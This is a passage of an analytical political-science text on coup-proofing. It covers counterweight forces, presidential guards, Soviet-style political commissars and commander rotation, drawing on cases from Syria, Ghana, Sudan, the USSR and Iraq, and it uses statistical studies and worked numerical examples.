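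Elite units guarded Homs and Damascus, but neither city was seriously defended. A soldier in a Republican Guard brigade stationed above the presidential palace told New Lines Magazine that he went to bed at 2:30 a.m. on December 8 after a guard shift. He said a rebel woke him at six, by which time every other soldier and officer in the brigade had left.

### How much coup-proofing explains

Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the intelligence services most directly. They had dominated the army for decades while competing with one another like gangs, and in Belhadj Klaz's view their control led to corruption, desertion and low morale. Events in Aleppo partly support this. According to New Lines Magazine's officer, about ten days before the attack each security agency predicted that it would come from a different direction, and only military intelligence was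 right. Conflicting reports can help a ruler look for traitors, but they leave a commander with too few troops unsure which road to block. Still, the agencies did warn of an attack, and for two months the leadership sent no reinforcements and built no new defenses.

Reuters puts more weight on pay, corruption and absent allies. One conscript near Idlib earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food. His outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, partly because others had bribed their officers to let them stay away. When his commander called to say that rebels were coming, he switched his phone to airplane mode, put on civilian clothes and left. Iranian advisers and their militia allies had also run much of the army's operational command. Many of the Iranians left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most of Hezbollah's men followed in October. Kabalan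 (2026) likewise traces the collapse to outside shocks between 2019 and 2024, including American sanctions, Lebanon's banking crisis and the war in Ukraine, and notes that the regime's security core had previously held together for more than a decade.

For eight days in early 2020, Turkish aircraft and artillery struck Syrian troops near Idlib while Russia gave the Syrians little air support. More than 400 soldiers died, including everyone in the command room of a Republican Guard brigade, but Syria Revisited recounts that the army largely held its ground. The regime was already coup-proofed by then, so coup-proofing alone cannot explain why the army collapsed in 2024. Between 2020 and the collapse, wages lost much of their value and thousands of experienced officers and reservists left, as did the foreign commanders.

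But coup-proofing probably made those losses more damaging. Belhadj Klaz observes that Hezbollah and Iranian officers had coordinated the army's separate units during its successful campaigns, notably between 2014 and 2017. The army could not coordinate those units itself, and Syria had no replacement for the foreign officers when they left. Commanders also had reason to fear punishment if they improvised. On December 1 the authorities arrested a brigadier for withdrawing his brigade without permission, and fear of similar treatment reportedly paralyzed other commanders.

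Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, argues that recruiting so heavily among Alawites made the army vulnerable to whatever happened to that community. Alawites had lost tens of thousands of men defending Assad, and then their living standards fell. According to New Lines Magazine, more than 30,000 young Alawite men were evading military service by the end.

Even then, no officer seized power. Sayigh thinks the senior commanders still in Damascus on the last day may have told Assad that they would not fight for him and advised him to step down. But they had no habit of acting independently in politics, unlike the Egyptian generals who eased President Hosni Mubarak out of office in 2011 and kept the core of his regime. The Assads' protection against insiders lasted to the end but did not stop a fast attack from outside. A passive army had been safe enough for the family while the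 main danger was a coup, but in those eleven days Bashar needed units that would fight for him and work together without waiting for orders, which his regime had long discouraged.

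## Do rival forces stop coups? Statistical tests across countries

Saddam Hussein and the Assads kept rival forces and ruled for decades, but other rulers did the same and fell. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. She therefore gathered data on a much larger group of countries, including many whose rulers lost power.

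### What De Bruin counted

De Bruin's (2021) dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It records how each state commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed its forces. De Bruin drew on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press reports and the memoirs of coup participants.

De Bruin counts a force as a counterweight only if it could plausibly oppose the army during a coup. The force must be outside the military chain of command and, as she explained in Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, must have access to the places that plotters try to seize. Iraq's Republican Guard met both conditions. A police force that patrols a distant border does not count because it is too far away. Syria's 3rd Armored Division helped save Hafez al-Assad in 1984, but it does not count either because it belonged to the regular army.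 A count of counterweights can therefore miss some of the troops that protect a ruler.

De Bruin's work covers traditional military coups, mostly in countries where the norm against them is weaker than in the United States. It does not test whether a counterweight would stop a sitting president who seizes extra powers.

### Fewer successes, no fewer attempts

To study whether coups succeed, her statistical models compare coup attempts and relate their outcomes to the ruler's counterweights. Her models of whether coups are attempted at all compare countries year by year, including the many years without an attempt.

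De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with rival forces. However, these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Military strength could explain the first result if strong armies both carry out coups more successfully and leave less room for rival forces. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin checked this and found that military strength correlated only weakly with either coup success or counterbalancing.

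A ruler can gain from a counterweight even if it provokes the army at first. Suppose he faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2.5 percent. In the first year after he creates a guard, resentment doubles the chance of an attempt and the guard is not yet ready to fight, so his risk rises to 5 percent. From the second year on, attempts return to their old frequency but only 30 percent succeed, which lowers his yearly risk to 1.5 percent. His total risk is higher with the guard than without it for the first three years, and lower from the fourth. On these invented figures, creating a guard makes sense for a ruler who expects to survive the next few years, but not for one whose officers are already plotting.

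Jin asks why counterweights don't prevent coup attempts if they make coups harder to organize. Officers who expect a presidential guard to shoot back should be more reluctant to attempt a coup. Perhaps they are, but resentment of the counterweights cancels out the deterrent. Or rulers may create counterweights mainly where officers are already close to a coup, which would hide any deterrent effect in the statistics.

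### What defeats a coup in progress

De Bruin's sixteen case studies suggest that rival forces stop coups mainly by resisting them, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. The cases include coup attempts against King Hassan II of Morocco, the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega and President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya. In August 1982, air force men seized Kenya's national radio station and announced that they had taken over. Loyal army units and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, recaptured the station within hours. Rival forces had not prevented the plotters from organizing, but they helped defeat the coup once it began.

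The statistics also suggest that counterweights work mainly through resistance rather than by keeping plotters from coordinating. If they worked mainly by preventing coordination, many plots should collapse before anyone acts, and attempts should be rarer. Resistance affects a coup only after it has started, so it can lower the success rate without changing the number of attempts.

Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined one form of resistance, the defense of the ruler himself. Matthews started from Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts and recorded what happened to the leader in 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters who captured the leader had about an 84 percent chance of success, compared with about 25 percent for those who did not. The chance of capture was 28 percent when the ruler had a presidential guard outside the army's control and 56 percent when he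 had none. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that holds constant other factors, such as the rank of the chief plotter.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how much a guard lowers a coup's chance of success. If a guard helps only by preventing capture, that chance is about 58 percent without a guard (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) and about 42 percent with one. This calculation treats both associations as causal and ignores differences between the samples. Matthews excluded leaders who were abroad and guards who joined the plot when estimating the chance of capture.

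Two of Matthews's cases show how the difference arises. In November 1960, rebel paratroopers and other units attacked President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in Saigon and took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport. The presidential guard held the palace long enough for two infantry divisions from outside the city to reach it, and the coup failed. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 men but no presidential guard. In August 1975, soldiers broke into his house and killed him while others surrounded the militia's stations to keep it from intervening.

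A guard can delay a coup, but other troops have to use that time to rescue the leader. In November 1963 the Fifth Division, one of the two that had previously rescued Diem, attacked his palace, and he died the next day. In Panama in October 1989, plotters held Noriega for several hours, but elite troops came to free him and the coup collapsed.

Matthews found no significant link between the total number of counterweights and coup success. This does not necessarily contradict De Bruin, because Matthews controlled for whether the leader was captured. If counterweights work partly by preventing capture, comparing coups with the same capture outcome leaves out that part of their effect.

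### When the new force provokes the coup

Ghana is De Bruin's (2020) clearest example of a counterweight that backfired. President Kwame Nkrumah had expanded the President's Own Guard Regiment, given it modern weapons and asked parliament for a new popular militia. Officially the militia was to help free Rhodesia, but it would also have been a counterweight to the army. De Bruin recounts in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that army officers resented losing money and recruits to these forces and feared that Nkrumah meant to abolish the army.

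In February 1966, while Nkrumah was traveling to Vietnam and the chief of defense staff was in Addis Ababa, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved troops from Kumasi toward the capital, Accra. The plotters soon held the presidential palace, the defense ministry, the radio station and the post office. One of the plotters, police commissioner John Harlley, justified the coup partly by accusing Nkrumah of raising a private army and secretly planning to replace the national army with a militia of fanatics.

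The officers could have acted on a mistaken view of Nkrumah's plans. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reviews research in which officers strike early to stop a ruler from cutting their resources, and sometimes misjudge him because dictators reveal little about their intentions. Rumors of another expansion of the guard circulated before the coup. Even a ruler who wanted only a modest second force would have struggled to prove it to an army that stood to lose from a larger one.

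De Bruin compared Ghana with Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba. In Mali, Modibo Keïta created a popular militia and also lost power to a coup, in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police forces and survived. When she divided her cross-national data by type of force, new militias and new intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt the following year, but new presidential guards and militarized police forces were not. A police force has its own work, so it may look less like a replacement for the army.

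This result is weaker than the overall one. Dividing the data leaves fewer cases of each type, so a real effect may go undetected. Nkrumah's officers also objected to both his guard and his planned militia. The four countries differ in other ways too. For example, Castro's revolutionaries had just defeated the old Cuban army, so it could no longer object to a rival force.

### Three measures and their different answers

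Other researchers have reached different conclusions about counterbalancing. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell 2012) measured it in two ways. By Sudduth's account, it found that rulers with more paramilitary troops relative to regular soldiers faced fewer coup attempts, and that fewer of those attempts succeeded, but that the number of effective military organizations made no difference to coup attempts or their success.

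In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) reexamined the second measure because they suspected that its effect changed direction. Coups would become less likely as a state moved from one dominant force toward two equally strong ones, then more likely as it divided its troops further. Nobody can stop the commanders of a single dominant force, whereas two equal forces each face an opponent of their own size. With five or six forces, several commanders may be able to combine against the rest, and no single force is strong enough to defend the ruler. Data from 1975 to 1999 supported this U-shaped pattern for coup attempts but not for their success. A model that fits only a straight line can miss such a pattern, because the fall and the later rise partly cancel out.

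De Bruin finds an effect on whether coups succeed but not on whether they are attempted, while Böhmelt and Pilster find the opposite. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The effective number of forces, a standard way of counting groups of unequal size, is one divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. Two equal forces give a value of two, while one large force and one tiny one give barely more than one. Suppose two imaginary countries each have an army of 100,000. Country A also has a palace guard of 2,000 under the president. Country B also has an armed border force of 100,000 under the army's general staff.

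| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of forces | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Paramilitary troops per 100 soldiers | 2 | 100 |
| Counterweights by De Bruin's definition | 1 | 0 |

By the first two measures, country B counterbalances heavily and country A hardly at all, but by De Bruin's, only country A counterbalances. Her measure is more relevant to resistance in the first hours of a coup, because the palace guard is in the right place and takes its orders from the president. But it doesn't account for the guard's size, and 2,000 men may not be enough against a whole army. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, wished she had compared the old and new measures directly to see where they disagree, particularly on coup success.

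Researchers also get different answers depending on whose coups they count. In *How to Keep Officers in the Barracks* (2018), Holger Albrecht and Ferdinand Eibl separated coups by senior officers from those by lower-ranking officers who lead combat units, and found that counterbalancing reduced the risk only from senior officers. A general planning a coup with several large formations must win over other generals, which is harder when they command rival forces, but a major can sometimes act with the few hundred men he already commands.

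This suggests that counterweights could also lower the success rate by changing who attempts coups. Generals succeed more often than junior officers. If counterweights deter generals but not junior officers, junior officers will lead a larger share of the remaining attempts, and the success rate will drop even if the rival forces never fight. This cannot explain Matthews's result, since his comparison accounts for whether a general led the coup, but it could explain part of the lower success rate in other studies.

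### Which came first, the danger or the guard?

Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to build a counterweight. *Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell 2014) cites a large study by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer that found more coup-proofing units in regimes at higher risk. If a president creates a militia after hearing that several colonels are meeting in secret, and the colonels later attempt a coup, the data will show a new counterweight followed by an attempt, whether the militia provoked the colonels or they would have acted anyway. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin believes that counterweights do provoke attempts but acknowledges that her statistics cannot rule out that the attempts would have happened anyway. Evidence from Ghana supports her view, because the plotters themselves complained about the guard and the militia, though plotters tend to give reasons that sound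 respectable.

The bias may also run in the opposite direction. *Coup Risk, Coup-Proofing Strategy, and Leader Survival* argued that a ruler in immediate danger may leave his army alone for fear of provoking it, and Jin notes that researchers are still divided over whether coup-proofing increases or decreases with the risk of a coup. Perhaps both happen at different times, because a ruler wants a guard when he fears a coup in the next few years but may not dare to create one when he fears a coup next week.

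*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters do not act without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. If a counterweight discourages the weakest plots, the attempts that still occur will be better prepared, which should raise the success rate among them. De Bruin still found a lower rate, so her figures may understate the protection.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) argues that once a coup has failed, dictators manage to add counterweights without provoking another. Kyzym used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counterbalancing in regimes that have just survived a coup with the change over the same period in regimes that have not had one. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap between the two changes is the effect of the failed coup. He found a moderate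 increase in counterbalancing. One reason may be that a failed coup exposes the ruler's enemies and leaves the rest of the army in a poor position to object. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin similarly found that dictators quickly concentrate power in their own hands after a failed coup, partly because they learn from the attempt whom to fear.

Kyzym's finding makes the simple statistics harder to interpret. If failed coups lead rulers to create counterweights, and countries that have just had one coup attempt are more likely to have another, then new counterweights will often precede attempts without causing them. A fairer test would look only at rulers who had recently survived a coup attempt and compare those who then built a counterweight with those who did not.

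It also gives a second explanation for one of the cases De Bruin counts as a success. Stevens survived a coup attempt in Sierra Leone in 1971 and then built up a paramilitary police force with Cuban help. De Bruin's comparison suggests that Stevens avoided a backlash because he chose police rather than a militia. Kyzym, who also uses Sierra Leone as an example, would point to the timing, since Stevens built the force after surviving a coup attempt. Both explanations fit this case, and they also fit Cuba, where Castro built his police after his side had won a war.

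### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Paying soldiers more does not fully resolve it. Sudduth cites findings by Powell and others that coups succeed more often where military spending is higher.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that a powerful enemy makes a coup less attractive. In their model, officers who overthrow the ruler must then use whatever strength they have left to defeat the rebels or foreign army that threatened him. This challenges the usual conclusion that a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy must build a strong army and accept a greater risk of a coup.

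In a simplified version with invented numbers, the army has a strength of 6 and the ruler's personal guard a strength of 2, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength. Without an outside enemy, a coup succeeds with probability 6/8, or 75 percent. If holding power is worth 100 to the officers and a failed coup is worth nothing, the ruler must offer them at least 75 to keep them loyal.

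Adding an enemy with a strength of 8 lowers the reward needed to keep the army loyal. If the army stays loyal, it and the guard together win with probability 8/16, or 50 percent. If it rebels, it must beat the guard (75 percent) and then the enemy alone (6/14, or 43 percent), which gives it about a 32 percent chance of winning. A reward of 64 is now enough, because a 50 percent chance of 64 is worth the same as a 32 percent chance of 100.

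The danger in this model comes from disagreement about the enemy's strength. A ruler who believes that the enemy has a strength of 8 may offer his officers 65 and feel safe. If the officers know from the front that the enemy has almost collapsed, they rebel, because a coup is then worth nearly 75 to them. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about a threat, more than the threat itself, makes an army disloyal.

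A counterweight lowers the army's chance of a successful coup, but it creates a second armed force that could also attempt one. If the ruler raises the guard's strength from 2 to 6, the army's chance of success without an outside enemy falls to 50 percent, and the reward it demands for staying loyal falls too. But the guard is now as strong as the army, and the ruler has to keep it loyal as well. Hafez al-Assad faced this problem in 1984, when he needed still other forces to contain Rifaat al-Assad's Defense Companies.

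### From a failed coup to civil war

De Bruin found that coup attempts are not especially likely to lead to civil war, but that the risk rises when the ruler has an armed counterweight. Such a force has the weapons and commanders to resist a coup. Because it fears being disbanded, it may keep fighting after the rest of the army has accepted the coup, which can save the ruler or start a civil war.

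De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In September 1963, officers removed President Juan Bosch without bloodshed. In April 1965, officers who wanted him back arrested the head of government, Donald Reid Cabral. Most units waited. The National Police was nominally a counterweight, but its members joined the rebels or, as Matthews recounts, took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. The Trujillo dictatorship had created the Armed Forces Training Center, an elite force with its own tanks, to watch the other services. This force fought back, and the coup became a civil war. American marines landed within days.

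Coup-proofing can also lead to civil war without any coup. Powell (2014) found that efforts to prevent coups raise the overall risk of civil war. Rebels have less to fear from a weakened army, and a ruler who removes a rival ethnic group's leaders from the government may leave them no way to seek power from within it. Philip Roessler, whose work Sudduth reviews, found that such purges in sub-Saharan Africa reduced coup attempts. But the excluded group can still take up arms in its home region, where the ruler has less control than in the capital.

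### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan has suffered from both dangers. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 17 coups there between 1955 and 2023, including failed ones. Omar al-Bashir took power in a coup in 1989 and divided the job of protecting him among the army, a powerful intelligence service and several militias. In 2003 his government armed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed against rebels in the western region of Darfur. In 2013 it organized many of these fighters into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a militia leader from Darfur known as Hemedti.

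The RSF fought rebels, but it also gave Bashir a force that did not depend on the army's generals. It first answered to the intelligence service, and a 2017 law gave it its own status under Bashir as commander in chief. Bashir reportedly called Hemedti "my protector," a play on his nickname. Hemedti acquired gold mines and earned money by sending fighters to the war in Yemen on the side of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and this income made him less dependent on Bashir.

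In April 2019, after months of protests, crowds camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. Hemedti declined to use his troops against them, and on April 11 the security chiefs removed Bashir. Hemedti had less to fear from a new regime than most guard commanders, because he had his own army and income, and the generals needed his cooperation. He became deputy to General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan on the council that replaced Bashir. In October 2021 the two men overthrew the civilian-led government they had agreed to share power with.

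Hemedti's calculation changed when politicians and diplomats tried to restore civilian rule. A framework agreement of December 2022 provided for merging the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. A quick merger meant Hemedti would lose the force his position depended on, which he had not faced in 2019. On April 15, 2023, the two forces began fighting in Khartoum, and each accused the other of starting it.

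Neither side could win quickly, because the RSF had tens of thousands of men in and around the capital and soon held much of it, while the army had aircraft and heavier weapons. Bashir's counterbalancing was not the war's only cause. Sudan had already fought several long civil wars, and foreign governments helped both sides continue this one. But if Burhan's deputy had been a general under his command rather than the head of a separate army, their dispute would probably have ended in a dismissal or another short coup.

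The army recaptured the presidential palace in March 2025 and drove the RSF from the rest of Khartoum that spring. In October the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months, and its fighters killed many civilians. Sudan entered 2026 with rival governments. The army held Khartoum, the north and the east, and the RSF held nearly all of Darfur. The heaviest fighting had moved to Kordofan, which lies between the two sides' territories.

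## Political officers: a second reporting channel inside the army

A political officer, also called a commissar, is an agent of the ruling party or the regime who serves inside an ordinary army unit and reports on its commander through a separate channel. He costs far less than a second army and hears conversations that a guard force across the city would miss. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces could protect Bashir or abandon him because they had their own men, weapons and gold mines. A political officer has none of these, so he cannot stop a coup by force.

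### Trotsky's arrangement

The Bolsheviks, the Russian communists who took power in November 1917, needed an army quickly but had few members who could command one, so they hired officers who had served the tsar. In the civil war that followed, these officers made up most of the Red Army's unit commanders (Connolly, *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*, 1981).

Leon Trotsky, who was building the new army, defined the commissar's post in an April 1918 decree, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*. The government appointed the commissars on the highest military council. Local soviets, the councils in whose name the Bolsheviks ruled, had a say in the appointments for their areas. A central bureau coordinated the commissars and wrote their instructions. Each commissar received the same reports and dispatches as the commander and countersigned the commander's orders.

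The commissar's signature vouched only that a battle plan had a military purpose and not a counterrevolutionary one. The commander alone answered for the plan's quality. A commissar who thought an order merely foolish had to let it stand and complain to the council above. He could countermand it only if he had grounds to suspect treason. In practice, it must often have been hard for a commissar with little military training to tell a foolish order from a treasonous one. A retreat, for example, can be sound tactics or the first step of a defection.

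The Bolsheviks also placed a secret police officer beside the commander and the commissar. Political scientist Adam Casey thinks this officer mattered at least as much as the commissar. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, he explains that the officer's official job was counterintelligence. But Soviet leaders saw foreign influence behind all domestic opposition, so the officer spent his time looking for disloyal Soviet soldiers.

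### Shared command comes and goes

Shared command suited an army whose commanders the party did not trust. By 1925 more than three quarters of the corps commanders were party members, and Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began to restore "unity of command", under which one officer is responsible for everything his unit does. The party extended the reform unit by unit, depending on how reliable it thought each commander was. According to Connolly, the reform covered the whole army by 1931. Political assistants stayed on but countersigned only orders about party matters.

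Commissars regained their old authority in August 1937, while Stalin was purging the officer corps. Casey says the purges killed 60 percent of the officers above the rank of brigadier general. The army did not strike back, which Casey attributes to the secret police already embedded in its units. The commissars helped screen the officers until the purge reached the commissars too.

In August 1940, after a costly winter war against Finland, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) restored unity of command and put a deputy for political affairs under each commander. Germany invaded the following June, and within four weeks the Presidium's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) brought the commissars back with a broader role than Trotsky had given them. In 1918 the commissar had checked the commander's motives while the commander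 ran the battle. The new rules made them equally and fully responsible for the unit's military tasks, which gave the commissar a reason to interfere in tactics.

The last reversal came on October 9, 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) acknowledged that the system had grown out of distrust of the commanders. It declared that the commanders had since proved their devotion, and warned that commissars could become a "drag" on running the troops. The most capable commissars were to take commands of their own, and the rest became deputies again.

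Saddam Hussein responded to defeat in 1986 by recalling many of his political officers, but Stalin at first responded to defeat in 1941 by adding more. He may have feared that summer that beaten commanders would surrender or change sides, but by the autumn of 1942 the remaining commanders had shown that they would fight.

### What the second signature cost

Time reported in 1940 that the commissar system undermined officers' authority and prevented quick decisions in the field. *Red Star*, the Red Army's newspaper, attacked the system's "dilettantism" that year. The Nomad Today goes further, claiming that every battlefield order in Finland first needed a commissar's approval. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because *Red Star* was defending a decision Stalin had already made, and the army in Finland was also short of winter equipment and of the experienced officers Stalin had killed.

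Still, getting a second signature takes time, and the delays add up. To use invented figures, suppose an order to pull back passes through army, corps, division and regiment, and each commander needs twenty minutes to find his commissar and persuade him. The regiment then moves eighty minutes late, which would matter little in a siege but a great deal once enemy tanks had broken through.

Divided authority caused more confusion when the political officer outranked everyone around him. In early 1942 Stalin sent Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief commissar, to the Crimea as the high command's representative. Mekhlis sent his own reports to Moscow and overrode the front's commander, Dmitry Kozlov. When the Germans attacked in May, they destroyed the front in about two weeks, and Stalin demoted both men. Few commissars could report directly to Stalin, so most did less damage than Mekhlis. Stalin still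 abolished the post of commissar five months later.

China's army still has political commissars, and critics say they slow its decisions. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) acknowledges this complaint but argues that a well-designed version could tie military operations more closely to political goals. Political officers also cause resentment. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* reports that many Russian officers and men despise the political officers whose role Vladimir Putin has expanded. It suggests that some commanders may one day support whichever politician promises to remove the political officers.

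### Detecting a plot and resisting a coup

Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, tested the effect of political officers in a cross-national sample of dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. He found strong evidence that they are very good at detecting plots, which prevents coup attempts, but that they do little to stop a coup once it has begun. This appears to be the reverse of counterweights, which De Bruin found make coups less likely to succeed but no less common.

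Matthews attributes both results to how regimes design the post. A political officer lives among the soldiers he watches, so he can notice that three colonels have started dining together. But when those colonels move their tanks, he can do little to stop them, because he is alone among armed men who take orders from someone else. A palace guard may know nothing about the colonels until their tanks arrive, but it is armed and can fight them.

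Suppose, with invented figures, that officers hatch ten plots. Without any protection, all ten go ahead and half succeed, so the ruler can expect five coups. A counterweight that cuts the success rate to 30 percent reduces that to three. If political officers instead uncover seven of the plots, three go ahead and half succeed, so he can expect 1.5 coups. With both measures he can expect 0.9, but that figure is probably too low. The plots that political officers miss will tend to be the smallest and best hidden, or those that a political officer has joined, and these may be harder for the counterweight to defeat than the average plot.

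Some of the benefit may come from deterrence, since the presence of a political officer, even one who is bad at his job, may keep a discontented major from mentioning his grievance to a friend.

### Why Soviet clients did not fall to their armies

The Soviet Union exported its system of political officers to its allies. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, compiled data on every autocratic client regime between 1946 and 2010 to test whether foreign support helped them survive. Support from the United States, France or Britain made no measurable difference. Casey found that Soviet support lowered the risk of collapse and that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

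He attributes this to each patron modeling its clients' armies on its own. American advisers wanted a professional, nonpartisan force, which in a fragile dictatorship became a rival to the ruler. Americans had trained the paratroopers who attacked Diem's palace in 1960. Soviet advisers instead helped the ruling party place commissars, secret policemen and party members throughout the army. These armies did not necessarily fight well, and Casey notes that the Soviets could not make Afghanistan's or Ethiopia's as effective as they wanted.

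Other features of these regimes could explain the pattern. Most had a strong ruling party, which can offer ambitious officers a career and organize civilians against a coup even if nobody monitors the army. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* argues that dictators from less professional armies often create a mass party to counterbalance their fellow officers, and that those who do should be less likely to fall to a coup. Yang (2015), in *The Party's Command*, compared communist states with coup-prone countries that were similar politically, socially and economically, and concluded that the command structure of communist armies best explains the difference. But the party staffed that command structure, so its effect is hard to separate from the party's. The best test would be a set of states with strong ruling parties but no political officers.

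Revolutionary origins are another possible explanation. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in social revolutions last unusually long. Such regimes build their armies from scratch and fill them with their own fighters. Casey agrees that many Soviet clients, including China, Cuba, Angola and Mozambique, had made their own revolutions. But he replies that regimes on which Moscow imposed the system without a revolution gained some of the same protection. Soviet troops complicate that reply, because they were stationed in much of Eastern Europe and would probably have fought a coup there.

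The finding also depends on which regimes count as Soviet-backed. Nkrumah in Ghana and Keïta in Mali both took Soviet aid, and their armies overthrew them. Casey counts Nkrumah among the rulers who lost power while trying to subordinate the army.

Nkrumah's overthrow points to a bias in the statistics on political officers. Military officers hate being watched, so Casey sees only three ways for a ruler to install the full system. The ruler can build a new army in a revolution, have the Soviets impose the system, or try it on an existing army and be lucky enough to survive the coup attempt that follows, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya in 1975. Rulers who fail lose power before they have a working corps of political officers, so a comparison across countries will probably overstate what political officers contribute.

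Creating the post of political officer is not enough to prevent coups. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *China Promotes Its Party Army Model in Africa* lists twelve African states that have adopted some form of the model. They include Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers have overthrown several governments, and Zimbabwe, where the army forced out Robert Mugabe in 2017.

### What the watcher must not need from the watched

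A political officer who learns about his unit only from its commander will not hear about a coup the commander is planning. *Heavy context dependence (2015)* describes how communist Poland handled this problem in the 1940s. The security officer in each army unit recruited his own unofficial informers. He had to brief the commander on his results, but the political section decided what the briefing would contain. The security officer was responsible for the conduct of every soldier in the unit except the commander. This left a large gap, because the commander was best placed to lead the unit against the government, and someone else had to watch him.

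Careers create a second kind of dependence. In the Soviet army of around 1980, the political deputy, or zampolit, had a say in his commander's evaluation and next posting. But the two men shared responsibility for the unit's results, including its place in official competitions between units, so each needed the other to succeed. Connolly considers this a healthy balance, and Colton argues that party organs and commanders in the Soviet military were mostly not in conflict. Good relations help an army function, but they are less reassuring to a ruler who fears a coup, because a deputy who shares in the commander's success has a reason to settle a problem quietly instead of reporting it.

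Iran's revolutionary government kept its watchers' careers more separate from those of the officers they watched. According to Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, an excerpt from Casey's book, clerics in an organization independent of the defense ministry served in units down to the platoon or barracks. They also approved every applicant to the military academies. The clerics did not need the officers' approval to continue their own careers.

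The report must then reach someone outside the plot. The Soviet secret police had its own channel from the barracks to Moscow, but its chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the August 1991 attempt to remove Gorbachev. Like Kzar in Baghdad in 1973, he controlled the service that should have warned of the plot.

A warning reaches the ruler only if the political officer hears about the plot, is willing to report it, and can get his message through. Suppose each of these has a 90 percent chance. If the three are independent, the ruler receives a warning about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). But if the commander controls the only radio and telephone, the chance of getting a message through falls to almost zero once the commander decides to act, and better informers can't make up for that.

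## Rotating commanders: a laboratory experiment and recent purges

Rotation means moving commanders between posts so that none builds a personal following. A ruler can do this without a second army or a corps of political officers, as long as people obey the transfer orders. Saddam Hussein transferred his commanders constantly for most of the war with Iran, and stopped when he needed them to win battles.

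### What a commander gains by staying

A general who has just taken over a division does not know which of his colonels would join a plot and which would report it. After three years he has seen them under pressure, heard their complaints and helped some of them get promoted, and those officers hope he will help them again. Suppose, as in the earlier example from Iraq, that each officer a new commander approaches has a 5 percent chance of informing on him. If he approaches ten, he has about a 40 percent chance of being exposed. If he knows his officers well enough to choose ten who each have only a 1 percent chance of informing, that chance drops to about 10 percent.

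Regular transfers leave officials little time to turn a region into a power base. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, named eight regional commissioners in January 1967, replaced five of them in August and kept rotating the posts at least once a year.

But a commander uses much the same knowledge to fight as he would to plot a coup. For example, he may rely on the same trusted colonel to keep a secret or hold a bridge. Sudduth (2026) argues in *Double-Edged Swords* that frequent rotation keeps officers and troops from forming the cohesive relationships they need in battle. A new commander also has to learn the ground, the equipment and the enemy he faces.

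### Maliki's Iraq and Bausch's two models

Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, feared a coup in a country with a long history of them. He set up an office that gave orders directly to commanders, bypassing the defense ministry. He also filled many senior commands with acting appointees, which avoided the parliamentary vote that the constitution required for division commanders and above and kept the appointees dependent on him. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State took the city of Mosul from a much larger government force, which collapsed.

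De Bruin still considered Maliki's methods rational. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarizes her argument that a coup has much more serious personal consequences for a ruler than a military defeat does. The fates of Maliki and an earlier Iraqi ruler, Abd al-Karim Qasim, support her. Maliki lost the premiership that August, when his own political allies backed another candidate, but he became a vice president within weeks. Qasim was shot by the officers who overthrew him in 1963.

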